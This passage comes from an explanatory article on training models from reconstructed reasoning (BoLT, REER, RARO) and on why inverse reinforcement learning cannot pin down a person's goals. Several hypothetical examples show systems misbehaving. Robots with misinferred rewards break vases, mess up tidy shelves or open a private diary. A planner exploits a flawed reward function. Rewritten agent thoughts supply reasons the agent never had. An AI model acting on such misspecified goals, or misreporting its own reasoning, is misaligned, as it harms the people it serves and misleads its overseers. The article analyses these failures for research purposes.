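Ruan and colleagues apply this to ordinary web pages, which have no separate question and answer. They cut each page into chunks of about eight sentences and pair each chunk with a "latent thought", a passage with the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led to it. In the training data, the thought sometimes comes before its chunk and sometimes after, so one model learns both to write text from a thought and to infer a thought from text. Markers indicate which task to do.

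In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote the thoughts, and the learner was TinyLlama, a much weaker model with 1.1 billion parameters. The learner had 480 million tokens of mathematical web text and a training budget of 8 billion tokens, including repeats. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school word problems) and MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science and maths).

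| Training text | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pages, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 | 27.3 |
| 8 billion tokens of different pages | 11.2 | 13.3 | 30.6 |
| Pages rephrased by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1 | 12.4 | 31.4 |
| Pages rephrased with reasoning added | 19.4 | 21.1 | 34.5 |
| Pages with latent thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 | 35.9 |

Training on latent thoughts improved TinyLlama more than training on nearly 17 times as much real text. Much of that gain could be GPT-4o-mini's mathematical knowledge passing to a weaker model. The fairest comparison is therefore with the fourth row, where GPT-4o-mini also supplied reasoning but mixed it into the rewritten page. The model trained on latent thoughts still scored 6 points higher on MATH and 12.5 points higher on GSM8K. When Ruan and colleagues separated the thoughts from the chunks they belonged to, GSM8K fell to 20.2%, so keeping each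 thought with its text seems to matter as well as the content.

### Letting the model improve its own thoughts

A learner that relies on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts can't get far beyond GPT-4o-mini. Ruan and colleagues therefore developed BoLT (short for "bootstrapping latent thoughts"), in which the learner writes the thoughts itself after a start on 240 million tokens of pages with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts. For each chunk $X$ it samples four thoughts, picks one at random in proportion to the weight

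$$w = \frac{p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)}{q(Z \mid X)}$$

and trains the next model on the result. The numerator is large for a thought $Z$ that is both probable before anyone has seen the chunk and useful for predicting it. The denominator, the probability that the learner proposes the thought after seeing the chunk, corrects for thoughts it proposes too readily.

Suppose one thought repeats the next chunk of text and another sets out a calculation that leads to it. The chunk has probability 0.9 given the copy and 0.3 given the calculation. Before the chunk is seen, the copy has probability 0.001 and the calculation 0.02. The learner proposes the copy with probability 0.3 and the calculation with probability 0.1. Each thought's weight is the product of its first two probabilities divided by its proposal probability, which gives 0.003 for the copy and 0.06 for the calculation. If the learner chooses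 between them in proportion to these weights, it picks the calculation 95% of the time.

In the main test, each round retrained TinyLlama from its original state on the same 1.92 billion tokens of pages, with thoughts generated by the previous round's model. MATH scores rose for three rounds and then levelled off, but with extra training on MATH's own problems they kept rising into the fourth. The models beat those trained on the raw pages with either the same number of passes over the pages or the same total amount of training. Sampling more thoughts per chunk also helped, up to eight, the most that Ruan and colleagues tried.

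GSM8K scores, however, fell over the rounds when the model was given only a few worked examples, although they stayed above those of models trained on raw pages. The decline disappeared after training on GSM8K's own problems. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematical text had made the model worse at understanding the everyday language of word problems.

### Later tests of inserted thoughts

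Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested inserted thoughts on general web text. The replication isn't fully independent, because Tatsunori Hashimoto is an author of both papers, but the set-up is quite different. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of real text. A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, inserted up to 32 thoughts into each page. With 32 thoughts, an average page contains a 424-token thought for about every 38 tokens of original text.

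Kim and colleagues measured how well the trained model predicted unseen web pages, and estimated how much real text a model trained without synthetic data would need to do as well. It would need 1.80 times as much to match training with inserted thoughts, and 1.48 times as much to match training with 32 separate rephrasings of each page. They note that Ruan and colleagues had found no such improvement in prediction on mathematical pages.

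But joining the 32 rephrasings into one long document, without adding any reasoning, gave 1.64, which is halfway through the improvement from 1.48 to 1.80. Some of the benefit of latent thoughts may therefore come from presenting related material together. Both methods also rely on a generator much larger than the learner, though Kim and colleagues give reasons to think the generator's size doesn't explain all of the gains.

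In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) also have a stronger model insert thoughts into training text. They then add reinforcement learning, with a judge model that rewards the learner for useful thoughts. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) extends the idea to software by reconstructing the planning, the order of work on the files and the tool use that might have produced a whole code repository.

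### Searching backwards from a good answer

A maths problem has an answer that a program can check, but a story doesn't. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, start from writing that is already good and look for a plan that makes it unsurprising to a language model. They measure surprise by perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones. Their method, REER, searches for the plan that gives the finished text $y$ the lowest perplexity:

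$$z^* = \arg\min_z \text{PPL}(y \mid x, z)$$

The search goes as follows:

1. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, drafts a plan for the request.
2. The model rewrites one segment of the plan in several ways, with the request, the finished text and the rest of the plan in view.
3. REER calculates the finished text's perplexity under each version and keeps the best, which may be the original segment.
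4. It moves on to other segments, until the perplexity is low enough or the search reaches its limit.

Unlike BoLT's weights, this score doesn't include how probable the plan was beforehand. In the earlier example, the copy would score higher than the calculation, because 0.9 is more than 0.3. Wang and colleagues instead discourage copying through the instructions to the model. They also keep one plan for each text rather than averaging over several.

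Wang and colleagues collected writing from a Reddit forum for story prompts, out-of-copyright books and public datasets. For the books, they had GPT-4o write requests that the opening paragraphs might have answered. The search produced 20,000 plans. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepWriter, on these plans and 17,000 public examples of reasoning, mostly about maths, code and science. The table shows its scores on three writing benchmarks, including HelloBench's open questions. The last column is the average over WritingBench's six subject areas.

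| Model | LongBench-Write | HelloBench, questions | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWriter | 91.3 | 82.6 | 71.8 |
| DeepWriter, first-draft plans only | 83.2 | 81.1 | 68.0 |
| DeepWriter, no prompted "hmm" or "wait" | 87.0 | 82.3 | 69.3 |
| DeepWriter, public examples only | 82.9 | 70.9 | 62.7 |
| LongWriter (8 billion parameters) | 76.5 | 80.1 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 83.1 | 83.7 | 75.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 97.8 | 83.9 | 78.7 |

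DeepWriter did well for its size, but LongWriter is a weak comparison because it started from a different base model. Other language models gave all the scores, and the judge on WritingBench was Claude 3.7, which also has the highest average there. Wang and colleagues say they avoid costly distillation (training on a stronger model's reasoning), but a model four times DeepWriter's size wrote the plans, and the public examples were distilled.

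Removing the 20,000 plans lowered the WritingBench average by 9 points, but it also removed the finished stories and essays, so the drop doesn't isolate the value of the reasoning. None of the variants trained on the same writing without plans. That comparison would have been worth making, since *R2-Write* (2026) found that reasoning improved open models' scores on WritingBench and HelloBench much less than their scores in maths. The second row is better evidence for REER because it kept the same texts but used first drafts of the plans. The search added nearly 4 points on WritingBench and 8 on LongBench-Write, so plans that made the finished text more probable were also better to learn from.

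### Learning to judge answers instead

A model can also learn from expert answers without inferring the expert's reasoning. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) does this by adapting GAIL's adversarial approach. One language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy writes reasoning and an answer, and the critic compares that answer with an expert's and tries to identify which is the expert's. The critic earns reward when it chooses correctly, and the policy earns reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. The policy's reasoning can take any form, because the critic sees only the answers.

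Once the learner matches the demonstrator, GAIL's discriminator does no better than chance, which makes training unstable in this setting. Cai and colleagues therefore let their critic, which plays the discriminator's role, declare a tie for a partial reward. With a tie reward of 0.55, one of the values they tried, the critic gets the highest expected reward by naming an expert only when its probability of being right is above 55%.

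They call the method RARO and compared it with two methods that are closer to reconstruction. In "rationalization", the model writes a justification for each expert answer and then trains on both. In "RL-Logit", it writes reasoning without seeing the answer, and its reward depends on how probable that reasoning makes the expert's answer. In Countdown, the model has to find a way to reach 24 from four numbers, and DeepMath is a set of general maths problems. For poetry, the table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

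| Method | Countdown (1.5 billion parameters) | DeepMath (7 billion) | Poetry (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on answers alone | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Rationalization | 12.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| RL-Logit | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

RARO did best on all three, but it was not tested against BoLT or REER. Rationalization neither reweights its justifications nor searches for better ones, and small models wrote them. Cai and colleagues suspect that these models were too weak to write good justifications, which would explain why adding them on Countdown was much worse than adding nothing. Poetry is probably hard for RL-Logit because even a perfect plan for a poem leaves the expert's exact words very improbable, so the reward is a poor measure of the plan's quality.

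The critic is also useful after training. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%. A plan reconstructed for one story can't be reused this way. But the critic doesn't give a readable account of what experts value, and Cai and colleagues list a more interpretable reward as future work.

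### Plausible reasoning and actual reasoning

Suppose Alice also reviews cafés and praises one for its hot soup and quick service. She may have enjoyed her lunch, or the owner may have paid her. If she would have written the same words either way, we can't tell from the review which is true. REER would probably still favour the explanation that she enjoyed her lunch, because a plan that lists hot soup and quick service makes the review's words more probable than the thought "the owner is paying me" does, even if she wrote the review only because she was paid.

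Part of the problem is that a model can fit text perfectly without revealing anything about the hidden reasoning behind it. The model in the puzzle example is right 26% of the time because it mixes algebra with guesses. Another model could write the same notes, ignore them, and answer 324 with probability 0.26. The two would give the same answers equally often. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) reports that standard training of hidden-variable models can reproduce the outputs without using the hidden variable. A different training objective recovered variables that matched the strategies, but on artificial tasks where the researchers already knew them.

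Ruan and colleagues ask GPT-4o-mini for the knowledge and reasoning underlying each claim. That reasoning justifies the claim, but it may differ from how the author came to write it. One of their sample pages explains why data should be centred on zero before a statistical analysis. The page's author says that juggling old and new axes is "very troublesome" and that the analysis would otherwise fail. The excerpt that Ruan and colleagues print from the generated thought is a textbook version of the second reason. It would help a student more than the complaint about axes, but it is a worse guide to what the author was thinking.

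Researchers sometimes replace the original reasoning even when they have it. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) describes training data for a research agent that had recorded a thought before each action. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote new thoughts explaining why each action was reasonable. It worked from the request, the earlier steps and the action, but not from the original thought. If the agent had searched for something because of a misunderstanding, the new thought would give a sensible reason for the search.

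This may do little harm if the goal is to produce good answers. Phan and colleagues found that TRICE improved a model more than training on human-written reasoning did, so human reasoning isn't necessarily the best kind to learn from. One possible reason is that people skip steps a model needs, much as a robot that shuffles can't use Alice's strides. Training on a mix of good and bad reasoning can also help. If the puzzle had four options, guesses would be right 25% of the time and would make up 53% of the reasoning that reached the right answer. Algebra would make up the other 47%, up from 20% before filtering, so training would make the model use algebra more often.

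Wang and colleagues' results also fit this. They instructed their generator to include phrases such as "hmm" and "wait", and without that instruction DeepWriter's score on literature and arts fell from 70.6 to 62.0. The phrases helped even though they came from the instruction and not from evidence that the original authors had hesitated at those points.

A model also may not use the thoughts it produces. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) cites earlier studies of Coconut and CODI, two systems whose thoughts are lists of numbers instead of words. Removing the thoughts often changed accuracy very little, as did swapping Coconut's thoughts between questions. Blanking out the thoughts of the paper's own system, FLaRe, did reduce accuracy. These results may not carry over to written reasoning, but the same check would work there.

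The gap matters when the learner has to predict what Alice would do in a new situation. A model that has learned from her reviews that she loves hot soup will imitate them well as long as the cafés keep paying her. But it will also predict that she would praise a café that serves excellent soup and pays her nothing, when she may not bother to write about it. An assistant that edits her drafts or acts on her behalf would have the same problem, since it would work towards the aims she appeared to have.

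Ruan et al. and Wang et al. judge their reconstructions by how well a model trained on them performs, which can't distinguish Alice's actual reasons from better ones. Checking whether a reconstruction is accurate would require a record of what the writer was thinking, such as notes made while writing. Software may be the easiest place to start because many repositories keep a history of changes with the programmers' comments. Researchers could hide the history, reconstruct it from the finished code, and count how many of the abandoned approaches and bug fixes the reconstruction includes.

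## What past behaviour cannot reveal about a goal

Suppose the record is perfect. The robot has a log of every step Alice has ever taken in her house, and it knows exactly how the house works. Even so, it can't work out what she wants from the log alone. The methods that infer a goal rely on an argument like this:

1. Alice was pursuing a goal.
2. The traces she left depend on that goal.
3. The learner knows how likely those traces would have been if she had had a different goal.
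4. Therefore the learner can recover her goal.

Any behaviour fits some goal, so the claim that Alice was pursuing a goal is hard to refute. A reward function that gives 1 to every action a person took and 0 to every other action fits pacing up and down as well as it fits laying a table. The claim is useful only if the goal is simpler than the record of what she did. If a single weight on broken vases predicts Alice's detours in twenty rooms, with the vase in a different place each time, it has passed a real test. It also makes a prediction for the next room, which a list of her past steps can't do.

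Traces often do not depend on the goal. A diary that Alice has never opened looks the same as one she reads every day and puts back. Even children know that some actions leave no trace, according to research cited in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022). Someone who lifts an upside-down cup of rice and puts it back will probably leave grains on the table, but doing the same with a cup of a few large rocks may leave no sign. A learner that knows the dynamics can still work out which preferences would have left a trace, and so where it has no evidence. This helps only if the learner stays uncertain where it has no evidence, which RLSP's robot did not do with the far-away vase.

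To know how likely the traces would be under other goals, the learner needs a model of the house and a model of how Alice turns goals into actions. It can learn about the house by experiment. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of watching Alice can supply the model of her decisions. Yet people seem to make such inferences about each other every day.

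Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument also needs the premise that no two goals fit the evidence equally well. If two goals make the traces equally likely, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged, however many traces the learner examines. For reward functions, that premise is usually false, so the learner can at most recover a set of goals.

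### Different rewards, same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the whole set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Oh's course slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition that such a reward function has to meet. For every state $s$ and every alternative action $a$,

$$\sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

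where $V$ is the total reward that Alice's policy goes on to collect. Her action must lead, on average, to states at least as good as any other action would. A reward function that is zero everywhere always passes, because both sides are then 0. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls solutions like this one silly, but the data can't exclude them. Ng and Russell's remedy, as Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, was to choose the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the most. That does produce a single answer, but the designer's rule selects it, not anything Alice did.

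Less silly alternatives are harder to spot. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9 per step, and $\Phi$ is 10 on carpets and 0 elsewhere. Alice gains 9 when she steps onto a carpet and loses 10 when she steps off. If she crosses a carpet one square wide, the loss comes one step after the gain and is discounted to 9, so the two cancel. Each extra step she stays on the carpet loses her 1, which cancels the benefit of delaying the loss of 10. She therefore behaves exactly as she would if carpets didn't affect her reward.

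*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) proves that changing a reward function by potential shaping never alters which policies are optimal. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the optimal policies. Any other change can make a different policy optimal in some environment.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains for several kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited data. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the learner knows how reliably she chooses, two kinds of change to her reward leave her behaviour the same. One is potential shaping. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose brushing past the vase knocks it over one time in ten, and Alice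 values a fall at −10 and a safe passage at 0, for an average of −1. A reward of +8 for a fall and −2 for a safe passage has the same average, so an Alice who enjoys seeing vases fall would take this route exactly as often as one who dislikes it.

A demonstrator who never makes mistakes reveals less about her goal than one who sometimes does. In the two-route room, an Alice who always takes the better route keeps the vase intact whether her weight on breaking it is −0.1 or −1,000. A Boltzmann-rational Alice sometimes breaks it, and how often she does shows how much she cares. If the vase survives 88% of many crossings, her weight must be about −2. Skalse and colleagues likewise found that when people compare pairs of trajectories, noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. They warn that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

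RLSP has less of this ambiguity because its reward function scores states using a short list of features. Such a function can't represent a bonus for stepping onto a carpet combined with a penalty for stepping off, or a reward that depends on how a risky step turned out. But the designer imposes that restriction rather than inferring it from evidence about Alice.

### Goals and rationality

The figure of −2 assumed that the learner knows how reliably Alice chooses. Let $\beta$ stand for her rationality, so that a higher value means she picks the better option more often. The earlier formula for the probability of an intact vase becomes

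$$p(\text{intact}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta w}}$$

Only the product $\beta w$ affects the result. At $\beta = 0$ Alice chooses at random, and at negative values she tends to choose whichever option is worse by her own standards. The table below shows four versions of Alice that behave identically in this room. The last column is for a robot that uses each version's weight $w$ to plan its own six-step walk, where it also earns 4 for each step it spends at the purple door.

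| Weight on a broken vase | How Alice chooses | Vase intact | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Rationality 1 | 88% | Goes round the vase |
| −1 | Rationality 2 | 88% | Walks through it to save time |
| +2 | Rationality −1 | 88% | Breaks it, and would do so without a task |
| 0 | By habit, whatever the reward | 88% | Walks through it to save time |

Halving the weight and doubling the rationality leaves Alice's predicted behaviour unchanged, but it can change the robot's decision when the robot has another task. The straight route to the door earns 16 and the detour earns 8. If the straight route leaves a vase broken for six steps, the penalty is 12 at a weight of −2 and only 6 at a weight of −1. The robot therefore takes the detour at −2 and the straight route at −1, and Alice's behaviour doesn't determine which weight is right.

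An ordinary weakness such as habit can reverse the sign of an inferred goal, without the implausible assumption that Alice reliably does the opposite of what she wants. Suppose Alice eats cake on 73% of evenings. If she is Boltzmann-rational with a rationality of 1, her weight on cake is +1. But if habit adds 2 to the appeal of cake without being part of what she wants, her true weight is −1, and she still eats cake on 73% of evenings. A robot that knows only how often she eats cake therefore can't tell whether to bake for her or help her avoid cake.

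Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour cannot rule out any reward function without assumptions about the planner, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. This holds even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour.

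They also use an earlier result about corrupted reward signals to show how large the resulting loss could be. Whatever the robot does, some reward function would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose the robot must keep or break a vase, and one choice is worth +1 to Alice and the other −1. A robot that always keeps the vase may lose 2 compared with the right choice. A robot that tosses a coin loses 1 on average whichever choice is right, and no other policy has a lower average loss in the worst case.

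The natural reply is that learners should prefer simple explanations, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that this preference doesn't help. Three useless explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- Alice has no goal, and her planner just outputs what she does.
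- Alice wants to do exactly what she does in each situation, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Alice wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce Alice's behaviour, and these explanations contain little else. A realistic explanation would also have to specify how strong each of her biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. An accurate account of a buyer would have to explain, for instance, why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

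Their claim that a realistic explanation must be longer is a conjecture. They support it by noting that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree about what is rational and sometimes change their minds. Whether the realistic explanation is longer also depends on the programming language, since somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. The argument about reversed goals is stronger because it assumes less. Reversing both the goal and the planner in any explanation, however realistic, leaves the behaviour the same because the two reversals cancel, and it makes the program only slightly longer.

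More observation won't reveal Alice's goal, because the reversed Alice acts like the original in every house. Asking her won't help either, because answering is also an action, and a person who always works against her own goals would give the wrong answer. The learner has to assume something it can't observe, such as that people tend to act in their own interest. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and think a few simple ones might be enough. In their view, noisy rationality assumes too much about people and simplicity assumes too little, so there are many possible assumptions between the two.

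### Different pasts, same room

A learner that sees only the room has all of these problems, because two goals that produce the same behaviour in every situation also produce the same rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that anything computed from a source of evidence keeps all of that source's ambiguity. The learner has another problem too, because two goals can lead to very different behaviour and still leave identical rooms, as with Alice's diary.

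This loss can be partial or total. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that Alice has a weight of −2 or doesn't care about the vase. In the two-route room, the vase survives with probability 0.88 if she cares and 0.5 if she doesn't, so finding it intact raises the probability that she cares to 64%. Now suppose a cleaner replaces nine out of ten broken vases before the robot arrives. The robot then finds an intact vase with probability 0.99 if Alice cares and 0.95 if she doesn't, so finding one raises the probability that she cares to only 51%. The robot would have to see about 14 such rooms to get as much evidence as it got from one room without a cleaner.

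If the cleaner replaces every broken vase, no number of rooms will show that any were broken. The rooms also can't reveal preferences about actions that leave no mark. Better simulation can't help with either problem. A perfect backward model would generate all the pasts that end in this room, in the right proportions, but there would still be no evidence for choosing between them.

In other cases, almost all information about the goal is lost. In Shah and colleagues' battery world, RLSP inferred a dislike of batteries, but a single room gives little evidence to distinguish this from a wish to keep the train running, so the choice depends mostly on the prior. More rooms could in principle separate the two, for example if some contained a spare battery next to a bin.

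### When the ambiguity matters

A robot doesn't always need to know the right goal. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their algorithm's policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's reward function, even if the algorithm never recovers that function. This works because, when reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same average feature totals earn the same average reward whatever the weights. If the robot breaks as few vases as Alice and spends as long at the door, she should be equally satisfied whether her weight on vases is −0.5 or −50.

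Skalse and colleagues' general condition is that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the evidence leads to an acceptable result. Most kinds of evidence they study meet this condition when the robot computes an optimal policy for the same environment. Noiseless comparisons between trajectories are an exception, because they show that Alice prefers one walk to another but not by how much, and the strength of her preference matters when actions have uncertain results.

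Even in the same environment, the robot may not find the best policy, and two reward functions with the same best policy can rank all the others differently. Suppose both rank the detour first, but one ranks breaking the vase last and the other ranks arriving late last. A robot that can't manage the detour would arrive late under the first and break the vase under the second.

The guarantee also requires evidence about behaviour. If the learner sees only the final state of the room, the reward functions that fit it may disagree about the best action there. For example, a robot with no evidence about diaries might open Alice's while tidying, even though nothing in the house has changed since she left.

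Even a complete record of behaviour may not show which goal a robot should follow when the dynamics change. For example, two reward functions can lead to the same behaviour in a house where a vase falls one time in ten, but to different behaviour in a house with uneven floors, where it falls half the time.

| Reward for a fall, and for a safe passage | Average when 1 in 10 falls | Average when 1 in 2 falls |
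|---|---|---|
| −10, 0 | −1 | −5 |
| +8, −2 | −1 | +3 |

Two reward functions that were indistinguishable in the old house can lead to different behaviour in a new one, where a robot with the wrong reward function goes out of its way to brush past vases. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward function that fits the old evidence perfectly can give actions any average reward. Their proof requires rewards that depend on the outcome of a step, so it doesn't apply to reward functions that score only states, like RLSP's. Such functions can still transfer badly, as RLSP's penalty on batteries would.

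Evidence from several environments can remove some of the ambiguity. If the learner also watched Alice on the uneven floors, only rewards of −10 for a fall and 0 for a safe passage would fit both averages, −1 and −5, leaving potential shaping aside. This is a good reason for a designer to collect demonstrations in varied houses, though doing so does not help rule out the reversed Alice or the one who eats cake from habit.

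Optimising an inferred reward function harder can also lead to bad behaviour. If the function makes Alice's behaviour optimal, a stronger planner in the same house will find nothing that scores higher. But a learner can compare her behaviour with only a limited number of alternatives, so it may miss one that does. Skalse and colleagues show that records of an optimal demonstrator put almost no limit on the reward in states she never visited, as long as going there doesn't become worthwhile. A slightly wrong estimate can easily make it worthwhile.

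A reward function can look safe in tests with a weak planner and fail with a strong one, as may have happened with Lindner and Shah's flipping half-cheetah. Suppose the function mistakenly gives one plan in 1,000 a very high score, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring plan it considers. If the robot considers ten plans, it has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan. With 1,000 plans the chance rises to 63%, and with 5,000 to over 99%.

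The learner may also be unsure of the dynamics. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse of Alice's problem, in which the learner knows the reward function and uses an expert's choices to infer how the world works. Suppose a doctor treating low blood pressure chooses one drug over another. If the learner knows that the doctor wants to stabilise the patient's blood pressure, the choice suggests that the first drug is more likely to do so.

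Benac and colleagues' method requires every action the expert took in a state to be better than every action she didn't take, by at least a fixed margin. Actions she took in the same state must be within that margin of each other. Infinitely many models of the world meet these conditions, so the method samples from them instead of choosing one. Benac and colleagues tested it on simulated grids, ten randomly generated worlds and intensive-care data. They report that it made better decisions than existing methods, and that the spread of the samples could predict whether the learned model would work for a new reward function. RLSP's sampling version could support a similar check on an inferred goal, by showing whether the plausible goals imply the same actions for the robot.

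When both the goal and the dynamics are unknown, different combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. The doctor may have chosen the first drug because it works better, or because she cares about side effects and it has fewer of them, even though it works less well. Benac and colleagues have an extension that learns both the goal and the dynamics, and they report that it performs about as well as the version that is given the reward. Good performance doesn't show that the extension found the doctor's actual goal, for the same reason that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm could succeed without finding the expert's.

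### What people infer from crumbs

Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) note in *Traces of Our Past* that psychologists have often explained social understanding by people's ability to interpret each other's appearance and behaviour. Lopez-Brau and colleagues tested whether people can also understand someone who is no longer there. In an online experiment, they showed 40 Americans 23 room plans, each a grid of seven by seven squares. Each room had a possible goal in each of three corners, one to three doors and a small pile of cookie crumbs. Participants used sliders to rate how likely the person who dropped the crumbs was to have been heading for each goal and to have entered through each door.

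The researchers compared these judgements with a model that resembles RLSP. It considers each door $d$ and goal $g$, and adds up the paths $t$ that could have produced the scene $s$:

$$p(d,g \mid s) \propto p(d,g)\sum_t p(s \mid t)\; p(t \mid d,g)$$

The model assumes that people take efficient paths and are equally likely to drop the crumbs at any point. Suppose the room has one door, and the only efficient path to goal A has six squares, one of which has the crumbs. Goal C has two equally good paths of six squares, but only one passes the crumbs. No efficient path to goal B passes the crumbs. The probability of the crumbs is then 1/6 for A, 1/12 for C and almost 0 for B, so the inferred probability is about 67% for A and about 33% for C.

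The participants' average judgements had a correlation of 0.94 with the model's, and the model was uncertain about the same rooms as the participants were. A statistical model that used only simple features, such as the distances from the crumbs to the goals and doors, reached a correlation of 0.49, even though Lopez-Brau and colleagues had trained it on the participants' answers.

In a second version, 160 people also saw where the person had gone, or which door they had used, on nine earlier visits. The participants combined this with the crumbs much as the model did (a correlation of 0.91). Another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and goals in their drawings closely matched the judgements of the original group (a correlation of 0.89), although their paths were inefficient more often than the model's.

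People's judgements matched the model less closely when the scene was more complicated. Another 40 participants saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one person or two had been in the room. The correlation with the model fell to 0.76, though with only 15 rooms it could plausibly be between 0.43 and 0.91. People and the model differed most in rooms where the evidence only mildly favoured one answer.

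These results are the best reason to think that the ambiguity is manageable in practice. People seem to infer goals from traces by working out what must have happened, and they are unsure when the traces are unclear. But the correlations measure how well participants' answers agree with a model, not how accurate they are. Nobody had walked through the rooms, so the answers couldn't be right or wrong about a real person. Research on what people infer from someone's messy desk or bookshelves separates the question of how people use such clues from whether their conclusions are true, and Lopez-Brau and colleagues present their work as an account of only the first.

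The participants also didn't have to work out the assumptions themselves. The instructions told them that somebody had been in the room, that every door was equally likely, and that the person had gone directly to one of three goals. These instructions ruled out wandering, changes of mind and every goal that wasn't in a corner. They also supplied most of the model of the person's decisions, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue no amount of observation can provide. In their view, people often agree about each other's motives because they already share assumptions of this kind. Visitors to Alice's house would bring similar assumptions about her, so their agreement wouldn't show that the assumptions were true.

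## When the assumed model of the demonstrator is wrong

A learner with a wrong model of Alice still gets a definite answer, and often nothing in that answer shows that the model was wrong. RLSP assumes that only one person acted in the house, that she could have acted differently, and that she is responsible for the state of the things she cares about there. Everyday situations violate each of these assumptions.

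### A busy owner, a shared thermostat and the air

Suppose Alice has ten untidy shelves and can tidy one each evening she is free. Over ten evenings, she works late on eight to meet a deadline and tidies a shelf on each of the other two. The robot then arrives and finds two tidy shelves. If RLSP models her as free every evening, it treats the eight late evenings as choices not to tidy. With a standard normal prior, it estimates her weight on a tidy shelf as −0.90, so a robot with no other task would start messing up the two tidy ones. If the model correctly ruled out tidying on those eight evenings, the estimate would be +0.67, so being wrong about which actions were open to her reverses the sign of the inferred goal.

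Now suppose Alice, who likes the flat warm, shares it with Bob, who likes it cold. Each has moved the thermostat five times, one degree at a time, Alice always up and Bob always down, so the dial is back where it started. RLSP attributes all ten moves to one person and infers a weight of 0 on warmth, so the robot turns the heating down to save electricity. One indifferent person would end up exactly at the starting point only 25% of the time, whereas this Alice and Bob always do, which hints that something is wrong. A model with two people could use that hint, but the dial still wouldn't show which of them likes it warm.

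Learning from many people, as Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest, works for vases because everyone prefers them intact, but it doesn't help with thermostats because people prefer different temperatures. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) point out in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that reward learning in general leaves open whose reward to learn and how to combine different people's values.

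The air in the flat contains oxygen, which both of them need. RLSP would infer nothing from this, because the air would contain oxygen whatever they wanted. The false assumption here is that people's surroundings suit them because people arranged them. The air suits people because they evolved to breathe it, and Shah and colleagues note that it stays breathable despite what people do.

RLSP can even infer that a person likes something she dislikes. Suppose Alice lights a gas stove on each of ten evenings when she could have eaten something cold, and the two features are the number of hot dinners and the units of carbon dioxide, which each rise by one per evening. Both features explain the lit stove equally well, so RLSP gives each a weight of about +1.06 and infers that she likes carbon dioxide as much as hot dinners. Shah and colleagues think such errors matter little for household robots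 but may become important for more capable systems.

RLSP also treats the moment the robot arrives as the end of Alice's plan. If the robot arrives the day before she moves house, RLSP will infer that she likes living among packing boxes. Shah has said there was no good reason for this assumption. The researchers carried it over from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, where it makes more sense because the learner watches whole demonstrations. They noticed the problem only when the work was nearly done.

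### Why more data doesn't separate aims from mistakes

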